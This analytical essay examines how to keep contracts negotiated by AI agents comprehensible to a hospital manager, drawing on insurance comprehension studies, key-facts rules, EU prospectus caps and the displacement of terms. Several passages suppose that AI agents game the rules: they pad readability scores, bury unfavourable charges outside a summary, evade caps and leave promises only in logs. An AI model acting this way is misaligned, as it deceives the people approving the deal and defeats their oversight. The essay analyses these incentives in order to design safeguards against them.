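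Despite Arbel's finding, a contract could be much harder to follow than a news story with the same score. The Flesch formulas cannot detect the embedded clauses that Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found to be common in contracts, and they register a rare word only if it is long.

### Scores and actual understanding

A drafter needs to know whether people understand a text better when its score is higher. If so, a score would give British courts an easy way to check that consumer terms are in plain and intelligible language, as the Consumer Rights Act requires. Conklin, Hyde and Parente (2019) tested the idea with travel insurance policies. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, they found no correlation between a policy's score and how well people understood it, but suspected this was because all the policies scored high, which may have left too little variation for a correlation to show up.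 The result is a reason not to treat a score as proof of plain language, but it doesn't show whether a clause that scores 12 is as easy to understand as one that scores 60.

There is better evidence for rewriting than for scoring. Schwarcz and colleagues describe three experiments by Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), who showed people ambiguous terms from two insurance policies and a bonus agreement, along with clearer versions. The clearer wording moved people's answers in the intended direction each time, though often by less than the researchers expected. In a 1994 study by Masson and Waldron, even the best-performing readers answered only about half the questions correctly on excerpts from a mortgage, a loan, a lease renewal and a property sale. With simplified versions, they got about two-thirds right. Both studies tested rewrites meant to make the meaning clearer, and shortening sentences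 only to reach a pass mark might achieve much less.

### The homeowners insurance experiment

Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) reports a survey by or for the insurance agency Goosehead in which 65% of policyholders agreed that they had no idea what their home insurance fully covers. That might only mean they had never read the policy. Schwarcz and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation in their own study by giving people only the few sentences that decided each question.

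The researchers surveyed 2,500 American homeowners and analysed 2,440 responses, after excluding people who gave incomplete answers or failed an attention check. Participants judged whether four losses were covered, on a five-point scale from "definitely not covered" to "definitely covered", and rated their confidence. A control group of 974 relied on what they already believed about a typical policy. The other 1,466 saw a description of each loss next to excerpts from the most common American template for home insurance, with the four excerpts totalling 756 words. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it correctly rated the loss as "probably" or "definitely" covered or not covered.

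The table gives the results for the seven losses, rounded to whole percentages. "Confident" means very or extremely confident.

| Loss | Does the policy pay? | Accurate without the text | Accurate with the text | Confident without the text | Confident with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house | No | 39% | 73% | 48% | 59% |
| An earthquake causes a fire | Yes | 62% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
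| A friend slips on the front walkway | Yes | 52% | 66% | 38% | 47% |
| A customer of a home business slips there | No | 48% | 64% | 35% | 46% |
| A deck collapses because of hidden termites | No | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| A deck collapses after the owner ignored warnings about termites | No | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| A faulty switch, which the owner had seen spark, causes a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% | 39% | 39% |

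The text helped with three losses, made no difference to one, and lowered accuracy by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points for the other three, although the researchers had expected it to help with all seven. Even where it helped, more than a quarter of readers got the answer wrong.

Their explanation is that people read until they think they have the answer, and then stop or pay less attention. The earthquake excerpt first insures the house against physical loss. It then excludes loss from earth movement, including earthquakes, and its last line restores cover for fire that results from earth movement. A reader who stops at the exclusion will be right about earthquake damage and wrong about the fire, and most of the readers seem to have stopped there. They saw the same excerpt in both cases, so the readability score was the same whether the excerpt raised accuracy by about 34 points or lowered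 it by about 25.

The faulty switch is similar. The excerpt excludes losses from "neglect", which the policy defines as failing to protect the property during or after a loss. The policy therefore pays for the fire, even though many people would call an owner neglectful for leaving a sparking switch unrepaired. The excerpt about people slipping on the walkway has no such reversal, and it helped readers with both losses. The researchers call their account speculative because their data cannot separate people who stopped reading from people who read on without taking it in.

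Confidence rose for six of the seven losses. The largest rise was 25 points, for the deck with hidden termites, where accuracy fell by half. In most scenarios, confident people were right more often than others, but seeing the text did not detectably strengthen that link. A manager who feels sure after reading the contract may therefore be wrong. Similarly, in an earlier study by Van Boom and colleagues, people who read an easier version of a car insurance policy expected a larger payout than people who read a harder version.

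The experiment has weaknesses. The respondents belonged to an online survey panel and had no money at stake. The correct answer on hidden termites is debatable. The two law professors who wrote the scenarios first decided that the policy would pay, and they changed their minds only after AI models flagged a later line in the excerpt. That is good evidence that the wording misleads even experts, but it makes the drop from 39% to 20% harder to interpret. If only "definitely" answers count as accurate, that drop disappears and the drop for the earthquake fire is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, but the drop for the faulty switch remains. The respondents who were given the text had more to read and might have tired sooner, but the results were similar when the researchers used only the first loss each person saw.

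The findings also may not apply beyond insurance, where drafters habitually grant cover, take some of it away and then give part of it back. But a supply contract can easily have the same structure. The hospital's contract could make the caterer pay if its food causes illness, except where the hospital stored the food badly, unless the caterer's labels were wrong. The manager's education would not necessarily help her understand such a clause. In the experiment, the 170 people who had degrees and said they had read and understood their own policies did no better than the rest, although a modest advantage could have gone undetected in a group that small.

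Plain-language laws in New Jersey and Pennsylvania discourage exceptions to exceptions, like the one in the earthquake excerpt. An agent could put the answer first: "We pay for fire damage, even if an earthquake caused the fire. We do not pay for other earthquake damage." Nobody has tested this wording, but a reader who stops after the first sentence at least knows that fire damage is covered. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest putting a warning before such provisions, telling people to read to the end of the section. They have not tested the warning either, and they note that it could draw attention away from other provisions.

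### Using a score as a screen

The agents should run the check before the manager sees the contract. A clause that scores 12 almost certainly has sentences that are too long, and an agent can rewrite it with very little effort. A reasonable rule for the hospital would require each clause to score at least 50 on the Reading Ease scale, using a fixed counting method. It would allow a lower score where a clause needs technical words, as long as the agent explains them.

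A clause that fails should go back to the agents, but a passing score should have no legal effect. Neither side could cite it as evidence that the manager understood the contract or use it to qualify for a safe harbour. If a score of 50 protected the caterer, its agent would have every reason to aim for 50, and the easiest way to reach it is to split sentences. A manager can also miss the line that reverses a clause, as most readers of the earthquake excerpt apparently did, and counting words and syllables won't detect that. Asking her what the hospital would owe in a particular month might.

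## Adding a key-facts document

Governments require key-facts documents, short summaries that go with the full text, for phone contracts, investments and health insurance. Anyone writing a rule for agreements between AI agents can see how those governments decided what the summary must contain, how long it can be, who writes it and what legal effect it has.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2243* (2019) sets the template for a contract summary that phone and internet companies must give customers before they sign. *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) requires a "key information document" for packaged investments sold to ordinary people, such as insurance policies whose value depends on the markets. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires health insurers and employers' health plans to provide a Summary of Benefits and Coverage.

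| | EU telecoms summary | EU investment document | US health summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Services, internet speeds, price, duration, ways to end the contract, features for disabled users | Nature of the product, risks and possible returns, costs, holding period, early exit, what happens if the maker cannot pay, complaints | What the patient pays for common kinds of care, exclusions, worked examples |
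| Maximum length | One side of A4, or three for a bundle of services | Three sides of A4 | Four double-sided pages |
| Author | The phone or internet company | The company that makes the product | The insurer or health plan |
| Layout | Fixed headings in a fixed order | Fixed headings in a fixed order | Fixed template, much of it in prescribed words |
| Legal effect | Part of the contract | Not part of the contract, but the maker is liable for some errors | Not part of the contract |

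### Which facts

Phone contracts are similar enough for a regulator to list the important facts in advance. Two agents may come up with a term that is on nobody's list, such as one that lets the caterer use the hospital's kitchen for other customers. For them, the form should consist of questions that any supply contract can answer:

- What will we pay in an ordinary month, and in a bad one?
- What do we have to do, and by when, to avoid losing money or a right?
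- How can we leave, and what will it cost?
- What happens if the other side fails to deliver or goes out of business?

The investment document must answer a question similar to the last one. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2014/1286*, it must explain what happens if the maker cannot pay and how far a guarantee scheme would protect the investor.

The form also needs room for terms that readers do not expect. Ayres and Schwartz's *The No-Reading Problem* proposes a warning box containing only those terms. The hospital's agent could approximate this by listing the ways the new contract is worse for the hospital than last year's. But a warning can also alarm people too much. Public Citizen's *Bambauer et al. Article on Defects in Privacy Disclosures* reproduces an abstract that defines a valuable disclosure as one that tells people something material without making them overreact. A bold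 line about food poisoning might lead the manager to reject a clause that every caterer uses.

### How long, and who writes it

A length limit has to specify more than a number of pages. The Affordable Care Act allows four pages in type of at least 12 points, and regulators interpreted this as four double-sided pages, which doubled the limit. The telecoms rule allows one single-sided A4 page in type of at least 10 points, although a company can exceed the page limit if it has a good reason.

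Another way around a length limit is to put the details elsewhere. While the European Commission was drafting the telecoms template, the industry body DIGITALEUROPE (2019) urged it to encourage hyperlinks to separate pages so that the summary would stay concise. The Commission instead required the information to be in the summary itself unless the instructions specifically allow a reference to something else, as they do for the prices of additional services.

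Two sides of A4 hold about 1,000 words, a twentieth of the 40-page contract, and the hospital manager could read them in four minutes. If each of the contract's 30 conditional terms took 30 words to summarise, they would fill nearly all of the space, so whoever writes the document has to leave some out.

In all three systems, a public body designs the form and the seller fills it in. For investments, public bodies also set the calculation methods. According to a European Commission memorandum, the European supervisory authorities had to draft standards for calculating the risks, rewards and costs in the document, because a product's maker who could choose the method would be tempted to pick one that made the product look better.

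Both agents worked on the hospital's contract, so it isn't obviously the seller's draft. The hospital's agent could write the summary and the caterer's agent could confirm that it is accurate, but neither should choose the questions it answers, just as neither should set the manager's comprehension test. The hospital should choose those questions before the negotiation starts and use the same ones for every supplier, so that the manager can also compare this contract with others.

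### When the summary and the contract disagree

Suppose the summary lets the hospital end the contract with 30 days' notice, while page 27 of the full text requires 90. The manager relies on the summary, gives 30 days' notice and finds a new caterer. The old caterer demands the minimum payment for the other 60 days, which is £90,000 at £5 a meal.

Under the telecoms rule, the summary would help her a good deal. Article 102 of the European Electronic Communications Code, *Information requirements for contracts*, makes the summary "an integral part of the contract" that can change only if both parties expressly agree. The hospital could argue that it had a contractual right to leave after 30 days. But the 90 days would be in the contract too, and the article has no rule for deciding between the two periods. The principle that unclear terms favour the consumer would probably settle the matter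 for a consumer, but it would not for a hospital, so a rule for agents has to state which text prevails.

The article also has a provision worth copying for cases where a technical problem keeps the company from providing the summary in time. The contract then takes effect only when the customer has received the summary and confirmed their agreement. At the hospital, a signature would not count until the manager had the key-facts document.

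The investment document has a weaker effect. The investor gets it before the contract, and it must be consistent with the binding documents. Under the British version of *Article 11*, on the legal database Better Regulation, the maker is not liable on the basis of the document alone unless it is misleading, inaccurate, inconsistent with the binding documents or in breach of the rules on its contents. An investor who can show a loss from relying on the document may claim damages. In the hospital's case, the 90 days would stand, but the manager could recover the £90,000 if she proved that she had relied on the summary. The rule for the equivalent investment fund document, also on Better Regulation, limits liability in a similar way and requires the document to warn readers of the limit.

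American pension law gives the summary even less weight. In *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), the insurer CIGNA had replaced its employees' traditional pension with an account that had an opening balance. Its summaries led employees to believe that this balance covered the full value of the pension they had already earned, but for many it did not. The trial court found the summaries misleading and ordered CIGNA to pay benefits as if the plan had contained more generous terms. It relied on a provision that lets employees sue for benefits due under "the terms of the plan".

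The Supreme Court held that this provision did not give the trial court the power to rewrite the plan. The majority reasoned that a summary gives employees information about the plan, but its statements are not terms of the plan. The employer sets the plan's terms but an administrator writes the summary, so a binding summary would let the administrator change the plan indirectly. The majority also feared that administrators would protect themselves by writing binding summaries in lawyers' language, which would defeat the purpose of a summary.

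The employees still won eventually. The Supreme Court pointed to another provision, which allows "equitable" remedies such as correcting a document that one side obtained by misleading the other. The trial court then used that provision to reach the same result, and an appeals court agreed in 2014, 16 years after CIGNA changed the pension.

The Court's argument about who writes the summary is weak for agreements between AI agents, because the agents that agree on the terms can also agree on the summary, and a person on each side can approve both. The argument about lawyers' language is stronger. If the summary binds its side, an agent has a reason to add "subject to clause 14.3" to every line. A fixed form and a two-page limit leave little room for this, and the form could ban cross-references.

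In the hospital's case, I think the summary should bind both sides wherever it contradicts the contract, because it is the text the people who approved the deal most likely understood. The rule should also invalidate any clause in the 40 pages that gives the full text priority, since the caterer's agent could otherwise cancel the protection in one sentence. Both agents can compare the two texts before anyone signs, so honest contradictions should be rare. Omissions are harder to handle, because a summary that leaves out a condition does not exactly contradict the contract.

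### Tests of short forms

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether simpler notices help people understand what they are agreeing to, using a fake online survey about risky sexual behaviour. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents saw one of six privacy notices with the same content, which followed the recommended practices for simple notices to different degrees, and a control group saw a blank screen. The policy was deliberately terrible, allowing the researchers to sell the answers and give them to insurance companies.

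The format had "little or no effect" on how well people understood the notice, what they expected their rights to be or how much they revealed. People who saw the policy were satisfied with it, but so were people who saw a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so the two researchers circulated their paper before collecting the data to reassure readers who might suspect them of bias.

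One format, a warning box listing the five most unexpected terms, improved understanding slightly. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a unit of the British government, reports in its review of earlier research that people who saw the box answered 1.53 of five questions correctly, against fewer than one for the other formats. That is still a poor score, and people who saw the box shared as much information as everyone else.

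The Behavioural Insights Team also ran six online experiments with 7,953 people for the British government in 2018, described in *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). Five measured how many of eight questions people answered correctly after seeing a contract or privacy policy in different formats.

| Document | Format | Correct answers compared with the ordinary format |
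|---|---|---|
| Terms for buying a T-shirt | Full terms in a scrolling box | 26.3% more |
| | Four key terms with icons | 33.9% more |
| | Four key terms as questions and answers | 36.0% more |
| Privacy policy of a price comparison site | Explanations that pop up as people fill in a form | 8.9% more |
| | Key points with icons | 6.8% more |
| | Key points hidden under headings | No significant change |
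| Privacy policy of a social media site | Icons throughout the text | 7.7% fewer |
| | Stories about a user, or boxes for opting in and out | No significant change |
| Mobile phone contract | Half the length, with or without emoji or a summary table | No significant change |
| Terms of a room-sharing site | Shorter words and sentences, worked examples, or an interactive slider | No significant change |

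The remaining experiment measured the share of people who opened a privacy policy. A label saying the policy took less than five minutes to read raised that share from 16% to 33%.

The phone contract is the closest of these to the hospital's situation, because everyone saw the full terms and some people also got a seven-point summary table. The table raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions it answered and lowered them by 6.9% on the three it did not. It also produced the largest increase in people's confidence that they had understood the contract. The researchers warn that secondary results like these are more likely to arise by chance, but the pattern is plausible, because a reader who thinks the important points are in the table will pay less attention to the rest.

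The worked examples on the room-sharing site had a similar effect. They raised scores by 9.6% on the questions they covered, but scores on the other questions fell, though not statistically significantly.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a better result when it tested new mortgage forms before adopting them in 2013. It tested 858 people in 20 places and reported that those who used the new forms gave about 29% more correct answers than those who used the old ones. The new forms, which are three and five pages long, replaced overlapping documents that two government departments had designed, so the bureau was comparing good forms with notably bad ones.

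### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments compared the short form with different things. In the T-shirt experiment, people in the control group saw the terms only if they clicked an optional link. Displaying the full text achieved about three-quarters of the gain that the summaries did. In the phone contract experiment, the control group saw the full terms, and the summary table produced no overall gain. A short form seems to help mainly people who would otherwise have read nothing.

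Motivation matters too. The Behavioural Insights Team told participants that questions were coming and paid them about 10p for each correct answer. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents were filling in a survey and had no particular reason to study the privacy notice. Some people may even prefer not to know. In an experiment reported in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky found that some people who showed they valued privacy also avoided learning whether they would lose it. The hospital manager is more like the paid participants because the contract is her job, but after a long afternoon she too might prefer not to learn about a problem that would reopen the negotiation.

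A standard layout also suited the mortgage forms because a borrower with two offers could compare the same line on each. Someone with only one privacy notice or catering contract has nothing to compare it with. The hospital would get more out of a key-facts document if the manager could compare it with one from another caterer's agent, or with last year's.

Researchers also measured different outcomes. Answering a question from a summary that contains the answer is fairly easy. Changing what people do is harder, but it does happen. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a laboratory study of 222 people downloading software, some of which was spyware. Of those who could read only a long licence agreement, 17% cancelled the installation, against 56% of those who saw a short summary first. Cancelling had almost no downside for them, while refusing the hospital's contract would leave patients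 without a caterer.

A hospital could test its own form with a method from *Clear Disclosures* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2024). Participants decide whether to accept or reject a privacy policy that contains some number of "red flags", and choosing correctly improves their chance of a cash prize. The researchers vary the size of the reward and measure how often people choose correctly at each level. They do this for a policy of about 1,300 words and for a 250-word version that a language model wrote. The hospital could adapt this by giving managers summaries of several invented contracts, some of which they ought to reject, and counting how many bad ones they sign.

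### Averages and omissions

A single headline number can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the hospital pays £8.10 for each of 6,000 meals in one month of the year, and £5.00 for each of 9,000 meals in each of the other 11. The average is about £5.18 a meal. A summary that gave only this figure would be correct on its assumptions but would leave out the one month the manager needs to know about. The drafter can also change the average by assuming a different number of bad months. With four, it would be about £5.78.

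The annual percentage rate on American loans has the same weakness. It combines interest and certain fees into one yearly rate, generally assuming that the borrower keeps the loan to the end. Someone who pays large fees at the start and repays early therefore pays a higher rate than the one stated. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) called it the simplest of all disclosures and said it had "demonstrably failed to improve borrowing decisions".

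One remedy is to show several cases. The investment document gives four, ranging from favourable to a "stress" scenario. But the EU's original method for calculating them relied, for many products, on the previous five years of prices, so after several good years even the "unfavourable" scenario could look attractive. The EU later changed the method. The American health summary gives the cost of having a baby, a year of diabetes care and a simple fracture, but only for patients who use doctors in the plan's network.

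The agents could calculate what the hospital would have paid under the new contract over the last ten years, using its actual patient numbers and wholesale food prices, and show an ordinary month beside the worst one. The next outbreak could be worse than any in those records, so the hospital should also specify one severe case of its own.

Omissions are more dangerous, because the phone contract experiment suggests that a summary makes readers less likely to notice the terms it leaves out and more confident about the whole contract. The caterer's agent has a reason to fill the two pages with food quality and leave the minimum payment on page 31. The hospital's fixed questions would catch this omission, but not all others.

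Under a stronger rule, the hospital would not have to pay any charge missing from the key-facts document. The caterer's agent would then have a reason to list every charge there, and a two-page limit would force it to drop or merge any that did not fit. This would have much the same effect as limiting the number of charges in the contract.

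## Capping length or capping conditions

Whoever writes a complexity cap has to choose what to count, because agents working under a cap will cut whatever it counts. Pages are easy to count. The different results a contract can produce are closer to what the reader has to understand, but they are much harder to count.

### Seven things to count

The last column applies each count to the hospital's contract, with an invented number of clauses.

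| Count | How to measure it | How a drafter can evade it | Hospital contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | Sides of A4 in a fixed type size | Smaller type and narrower margins, if the rule does not fix them | 40 |
| Words | A software count, with a rule for figures and tables | Abbreviations, formulas, no examples | About 20,000 |
| Clauses | Numbered paragraphs | Merge two clauses into one | 160 |
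| Conditions | Future events that change what somebody owes | Turn an "if" into a formula or a definition | 30 |
| Exceptions to exceptions | The times a rule reverses an earlier reversal | Restate the rule without "except" or "unless" | 1, on who pays if food causes illness |
| Cross-references | Places that send the reader elsewhere | Replace ten references to parts of a document with one reference to all of it | 12 outside documents, plus links between clauses |
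| Distinct outcomes | Different results across all combinations of conditions | Cover several results with one vague phrase | Up to 2³⁰, just over a billion |

The contract fills 40 pages at 500 words a page but only 25 at 800, so a page cap depends on layout. A word cap avoids this problem, but it counts helpful words the same as harmful ones. An agent short of space would probably delete the worked example showing that a meal can cost £8.10 before it gave up the minimum payment. A word cap should therefore exclude worked examples.

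A cap on the number of clauses works against the readability screen. An agent can raise an agreement's Flesch score by splitting sentences and stay under the cap by putting them all under one number, so it can satisfy both rules with a few very long clauses made of short sentences.

Searching for "if" and "unless" misses many conditions. "The price is £5.00 times this month's food index, divided by last year's" contains neither word but can produce hundreds of prices. A cap on the number of possible prices would push the agents towards a table with a dozen price steps, which is harder to follow than the formula. The cap should instead count the events that can change the outcome, and here there is only one, a change in the food index. Both agents are trying to get the deal approved, so the hospital needs a separate tool or a person to list the events.

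Evading a cap can even help the reader. The clause on food that makes patients ill contains an exception to an exception, which an agent can avoid by writing, "If our food makes patients ill, we pay if our labels were wrong or if you stored the food properly." This keeps the same obligations and both conditions, but no line reverses an earlier one.

None of these counts detects deliberate vagueness, such as the "appropriate adjustment" that left open who pays for cold meals. Any cap gives agents a reason to write such phrases, so the rule should also make them list the questions they have not settled.

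### Ten conditions on one page

Length is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose one page of a contract uses 300 words to list ten surcharges on the price of a meal, each triggered by a different event, such as a fuel shortage or a strike. If the events can occur in any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. If the surcharges double from 1p to £5.12, each case gives a different price, and the total surcharge can be anything from nothing to £10.23.

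A hospital group with 500 delivery addresses might need 20 pages to list them. The list is harmless because no address changes the meaning of another, and a clerk can check them one at a time. If the hospital's contract is 40 pages long and 15 of those pages are menus and delivery times, the agents could meet a 25-page cap by removing those 15 pages and keeping all 30 conditions.

The number of cases can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. If each of the ten surcharges were 1p, there would still be 1,024 cases but only 11 possible prices. Even with the doubling surcharges, the manager only has to know the basic price and the ten surcharges, and add the ones that apply. Her task gets harder when one condition changes the effect of another. If any pair of the ten could have a joint effect of its own, she would need 56 numbers (the basic price, ten separate effects and 45 joint ones).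 If every combination could have its own rule, she would need 1,024.

### Counting conditions that act on the same payment

The clauses on food prices, patient numbers and minimum payments interact in this way, and with the figures used so far, these three clauses alone produce four cases.

| Wholesale food | Meals ordered in the month | Hospital's bill | Cost per meal eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,000 | £45,000 | £5.00 |
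| Normal | 6,000 | £45,000 | £7.50 |
| Expensive | 9,000 | £48,600 | £5.40 |
| Expensive | 6,000 | £48,600 | £8.10 |

The hospital's right to order fewer meals saves it nothing, because the minimum payment cancels it. This is easier to see in the table than in the clauses. A cap on distinct outcomes also needs a definition of "outcome", because the table has only two different bills but four different costs per meal, and an agent trying to get under a cap would count the bills.

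A cap on the total number of conditions counts a condition about parking at the kitchen door the same as one that changes the monthly bill. It would make more sense to limit how many conditions can affect the same payment or duty. Suppose nine of the 30 conditions affect the monthly bill, and the other 21 fall into seven unrelated groups of three, on matters such as late deliveries and access to the kitchen. The bill then has 2⁹ = 512 cases and each small group has eight, for a total of 568, compared with about a billion if all 30 conditions interacted. Limiting the bill to four conditions would reduce the total to 72, and the bill's 16 cases would fit in a table on half a page.

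The caterer's agent could try to get round a four-condition cap by splitting the bill into a price, a surcharge and a service fee, with four conditions on each. The cap should therefore apply to all the conditions that affect the hospital's total monthly payment. Four is a judgement about the largest number of conditions for which a complete table of cases stays short enough for a busy person to read line by line.

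### The European cap on share prospectuses

Legislators have mostly chosen to cap length. A prospectus describes a company and the securities it wants to sell, so that investors can decide whether to buy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2809* (2024), part of the Listing Act package, has limited a prospectus for shares to 300 printed sides of A4 since 5 June 2026. Since March 2026, companies whose securities have already traded for at least 18 months have been able to use a shorter "follow-on" prospectus, limited to 50 sides for shares. A version for smaller companies has a limit of 75 pages (Bloss, Hirschmann and Schneider, *How EU Prospectus Rule Changes May Boost Market Access*, 2026).

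The legislators said that some prospectuses had grown too long for investors to make an informed decision and too expensive for companies to produce, and that lengths varied greatly between countries. The limit may well reduce companies' costs and the variation between countries, but it does little for readers. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, 300 pages take eight hours to read and 50 pages take an hour and 20 minutes. The hospital could keep its 40-page contract under even the 50-page limit without removing any conditions.

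The eight hours also leave out everything that the regulation excludes from the count:

- the summary at the front
- documents that the prospectus incorporates by reference
- extra information from companies with a complex financial history, or with a deal that greatly changes their size
- information in a "universal registration document", a general description of the company that it can reuse for several offers

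These exclusions leave the most complicated companies with the weakest limit, though some are understandable, since a company with a complicated history has more to explain. The European Union sets no page limit for securities other than shares, on the grounds that they include complex instruments, but readers probably need the most help with those.

Incorporation by reference is the biggest gap in the page limit. Companies must include their management report, but it counts toward the limit only if they copy it out instead of incorporating it by reference. Even Better Finance (2025), a European federation of investor groups, argued that the 50-page limit made it impractical to reproduce full financial tables, and asked for hyperlinks to them instead. The regulation is much stricter about the summary of a follow-on prospectus, which can be at most seven sides, plus one for each guarantor,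 and cannot contain cross-references or incorporate anything by reference. These rules are a good model for the hospital's key-facts document.

The 300-page cap does not apply if a company lists securities in the Union and at the same time sells them to investors in a country outside it where law or market practice calls for an offering document. The law firm Freshfields read this exemption in June 2024 as covering private sales to large American investors under Rule 144A. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), noted that American-style discussion of a company's results might push a share prospectus past 300 pages. Many of the largest offers are therefore probably exempt.

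Freshfields also objected that legislators had limited what a company can disclose but had not changed its liability for leaving something out, so a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to use the exclusions. The hospital's agents would face a different problem, because leaving a term out of a contract changes the deal itself, whereas leaving a risk out of a prospectus doesn't remove the risk. General contract law would then decide what happens, so the manager would need to know which questions the cap had left to the courts.

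### The cap's first months

The regulation requires only "characters of readable size". It leaves the details to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, which was due to submit draft standards on fonts and layout by 5 December 2025. Walkers' *Listing Act* (2025), a law firm's progress report from later that month, found that ESMA had not publicly submitted them and that the European Commission had classed them as "non-essential". Bloss and colleagues do not expect the standards before 1 October 2027. Until then, if its national regulator accepted the type as readable, a company could fit 600 words on a page, which would turn the eight hours into 12.

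ESMA's 2026 guidance has dealt mainly with the changeover. In February, ESMA's *Implementation of certain changes to the Prospectus Regulation* (2026) asked national regulators to let companies keep using registration documents, the part of a prospectus that describes the company, if a regulator had approved them by 4 June. These stay valid under the old rules for 12 months, so the new limit will presumably not apply to parts of some prospectuses until mid-2027. In a second statement, in May, ESMA recommended that companies consult the Commission's new rules on format and content before those rules took effect (Hogan Lovells, *ESMA provides clarity on prospectus requirements*, 2026). In September, ESMA (2026) updated its published answers to common questions and began consulting on disclosure guidelines, which it expects to finish in the second quarter of 2027.

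Four months after the 300-page limit began, there is little evidence of how companies have responded. The stock exchange operator Euronext has published templates for the three main kinds of prospectus, but nobody seems to have compared page counts from before and after the limit. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the Listing Act also reduced the required content, for example from three years of accounts to two, so prospectuses might get shorter even without a cap.

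Lawyers' predictions are the best guide for now. Bloss and colleagues think investors in large international offers will want far more information than the new short formats contain. They expect many companies to publish a full prospectus voluntarily, or to add an equally detailed offering memorandum that needs no regulator's approval. Their firm advises such companies, but the predictions follow from the incentives. If a company adds a memorandum, investors would have a short official document and a long unofficial one to read.

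### One subject at a time

Like the hospital's manager, voters on ballot measures must accept or reject a legal text that somebody else wrote. Florida limits the title of a citizens' proposal to change the state constitution to 15 words, and its ballot summary to 75. These limits do not apply to the amendment itself, but the state's single-subject rule generally restricts it to one subject. The rule is meant to stop campaigners from attaching an unpopular idea to a popular one, or from combining two ideas that would each lose alone.

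The rule does not bind everyone who can propose an amendment. In 2018, a state commission that periodically reviews the constitution combined bans on offshore drilling and indoor vaping in one amendment. About 69% of voters approved it, but the result does not show how many of them wanted the vaping ban.

Counting subjects is also a matter of opinion, since "the environment" could be one subject or 50. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen (2010), in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule*, studied the votes of appeal judges in five American states from 1997 to 2006. Where courts enforced the rule strictly, judges upheld 83% of the measures their party affiliation suggested they would like, and 42% of those it suggested they would dislike. Where courts were lenient, party affiliation made little difference. The study does not show whether voters understand single-subject measures any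 better. But it is a reason to avoid caps based on units that are open to interpretation, because whoever counts them can reach the answer they prefer.

Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert (2010), in *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule*, proposed a less elastic test. Roughly, two proposals belong on separate ballots if voters can judge one without knowing whether the other passes. The test works well on the hospital's contract. The manager cannot judge the minimum payment without knowing about the right to order fewer meals, so she should see and approve those clauses together. She can judge separately whether the caterer may use the hospital's kitchen to cook for other customers, so the agents should ask her about that separately.

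The manager could then refuse the kitchen clause and her patients would still be fed, but the caterer's agent may have offered £5.00 a meal only because it expected to get the kitchen. The agents would therefore have to quote prices with and without the kitchen. This gives the manager one more line to read, but she can see what the clause is worth.

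## How complexity leaves the approved text

Suppose the hospital imposes a 25-page limit, and within the hour the two agents return a contract of exactly 25 pages. They may have dropped the least important terms, or they may have moved them somewhere the limit doesn't apply. If a term is dropped, one side loses whatever it was worth, but neither side loses much if it is moved. *Displacement* is the movement of complexity out of the text a rule covers into places it does not cover. It can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent instructed to meet the limit and keep the value of the deal can do both by moving terms.

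### Text kept somewhere else

The simplest place to put surplus text is an annex or schedule, which usually binds the parties as much as the main text does. When European governments were rewriting a treaty in 2007, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted the phrase "free and undistorted competition" removed. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, recounts in *The EU Treaty is the same as the Constitution* that the phrase was taken out and that the British then had the same commitment put into an annexed protocol. He calls the concession more symbolic than substantial.

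Incorporation by reference moves text out of the approved document, and incorporated documents do not count towards the European page limit on prospectuses. In 1966, the US Congress let federal agencies make a document part of a regulation by naming it, partly to keep the government's official journal from growing. By 2011, federal regulations contained nearly 9,500 references to outside standards, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Private organisations wrote many of those standards and charge for some of them, so a business may have to pay to read rules that bind it. If an agreement links to a web page, whoever runs the page can change it after the manager has signed.

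Definitions shorten a text by replacing many words with one. Banks usually record an interest-rate swap in a confirmation of a few pages that relies on a book of definitions from their trade association, ISDA. This works well for them because they use the same book for thousands of deals, but the hospital's manager would have to learn definitions that the agents invented for a single contract. She could also misread an ordinary word that the contract uses in a special sense, as many homeowners apparently did with "neglect" in their insurance.

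A side letter is a separate and often confidential agreement that changes the effect of the main one. In the 1990s, the American software company Informix recorded sales based on signed contracts, while side agreements gave some customers a right to refunds. Anyone who approved the accounts after reading only the contracts would have seen firm sales. The American markets regulator brought a case against the company in 2000. Two AI agents could create a similar problem without meaning to deceive anyone if the caterer's agent promised during the negotiation to waive the minimum payment in August and the promise appeared only in the log.

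### Decisions left for later

A contract can also get shorter by leaving a question open and naming somebody to answer it. Credit default swaps pay out when a borrower fails to honour its debts, and a committee of dealers and investors decides whether that has happened. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, the committee found on 1 March that no such event had occurred. On 9 March, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to take part, it found that one had. Specialists may be happy with this arrangement, but nobody could have worked out the answer from the contract alone.

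A formula raises the same problem when someone supplies one of its numbers later. A great many loans and derivatives used to depend on Libor, an interest rate that banks estimated every day. In 2012, regulators fined Barclays for submitting estimates that suited its traders.

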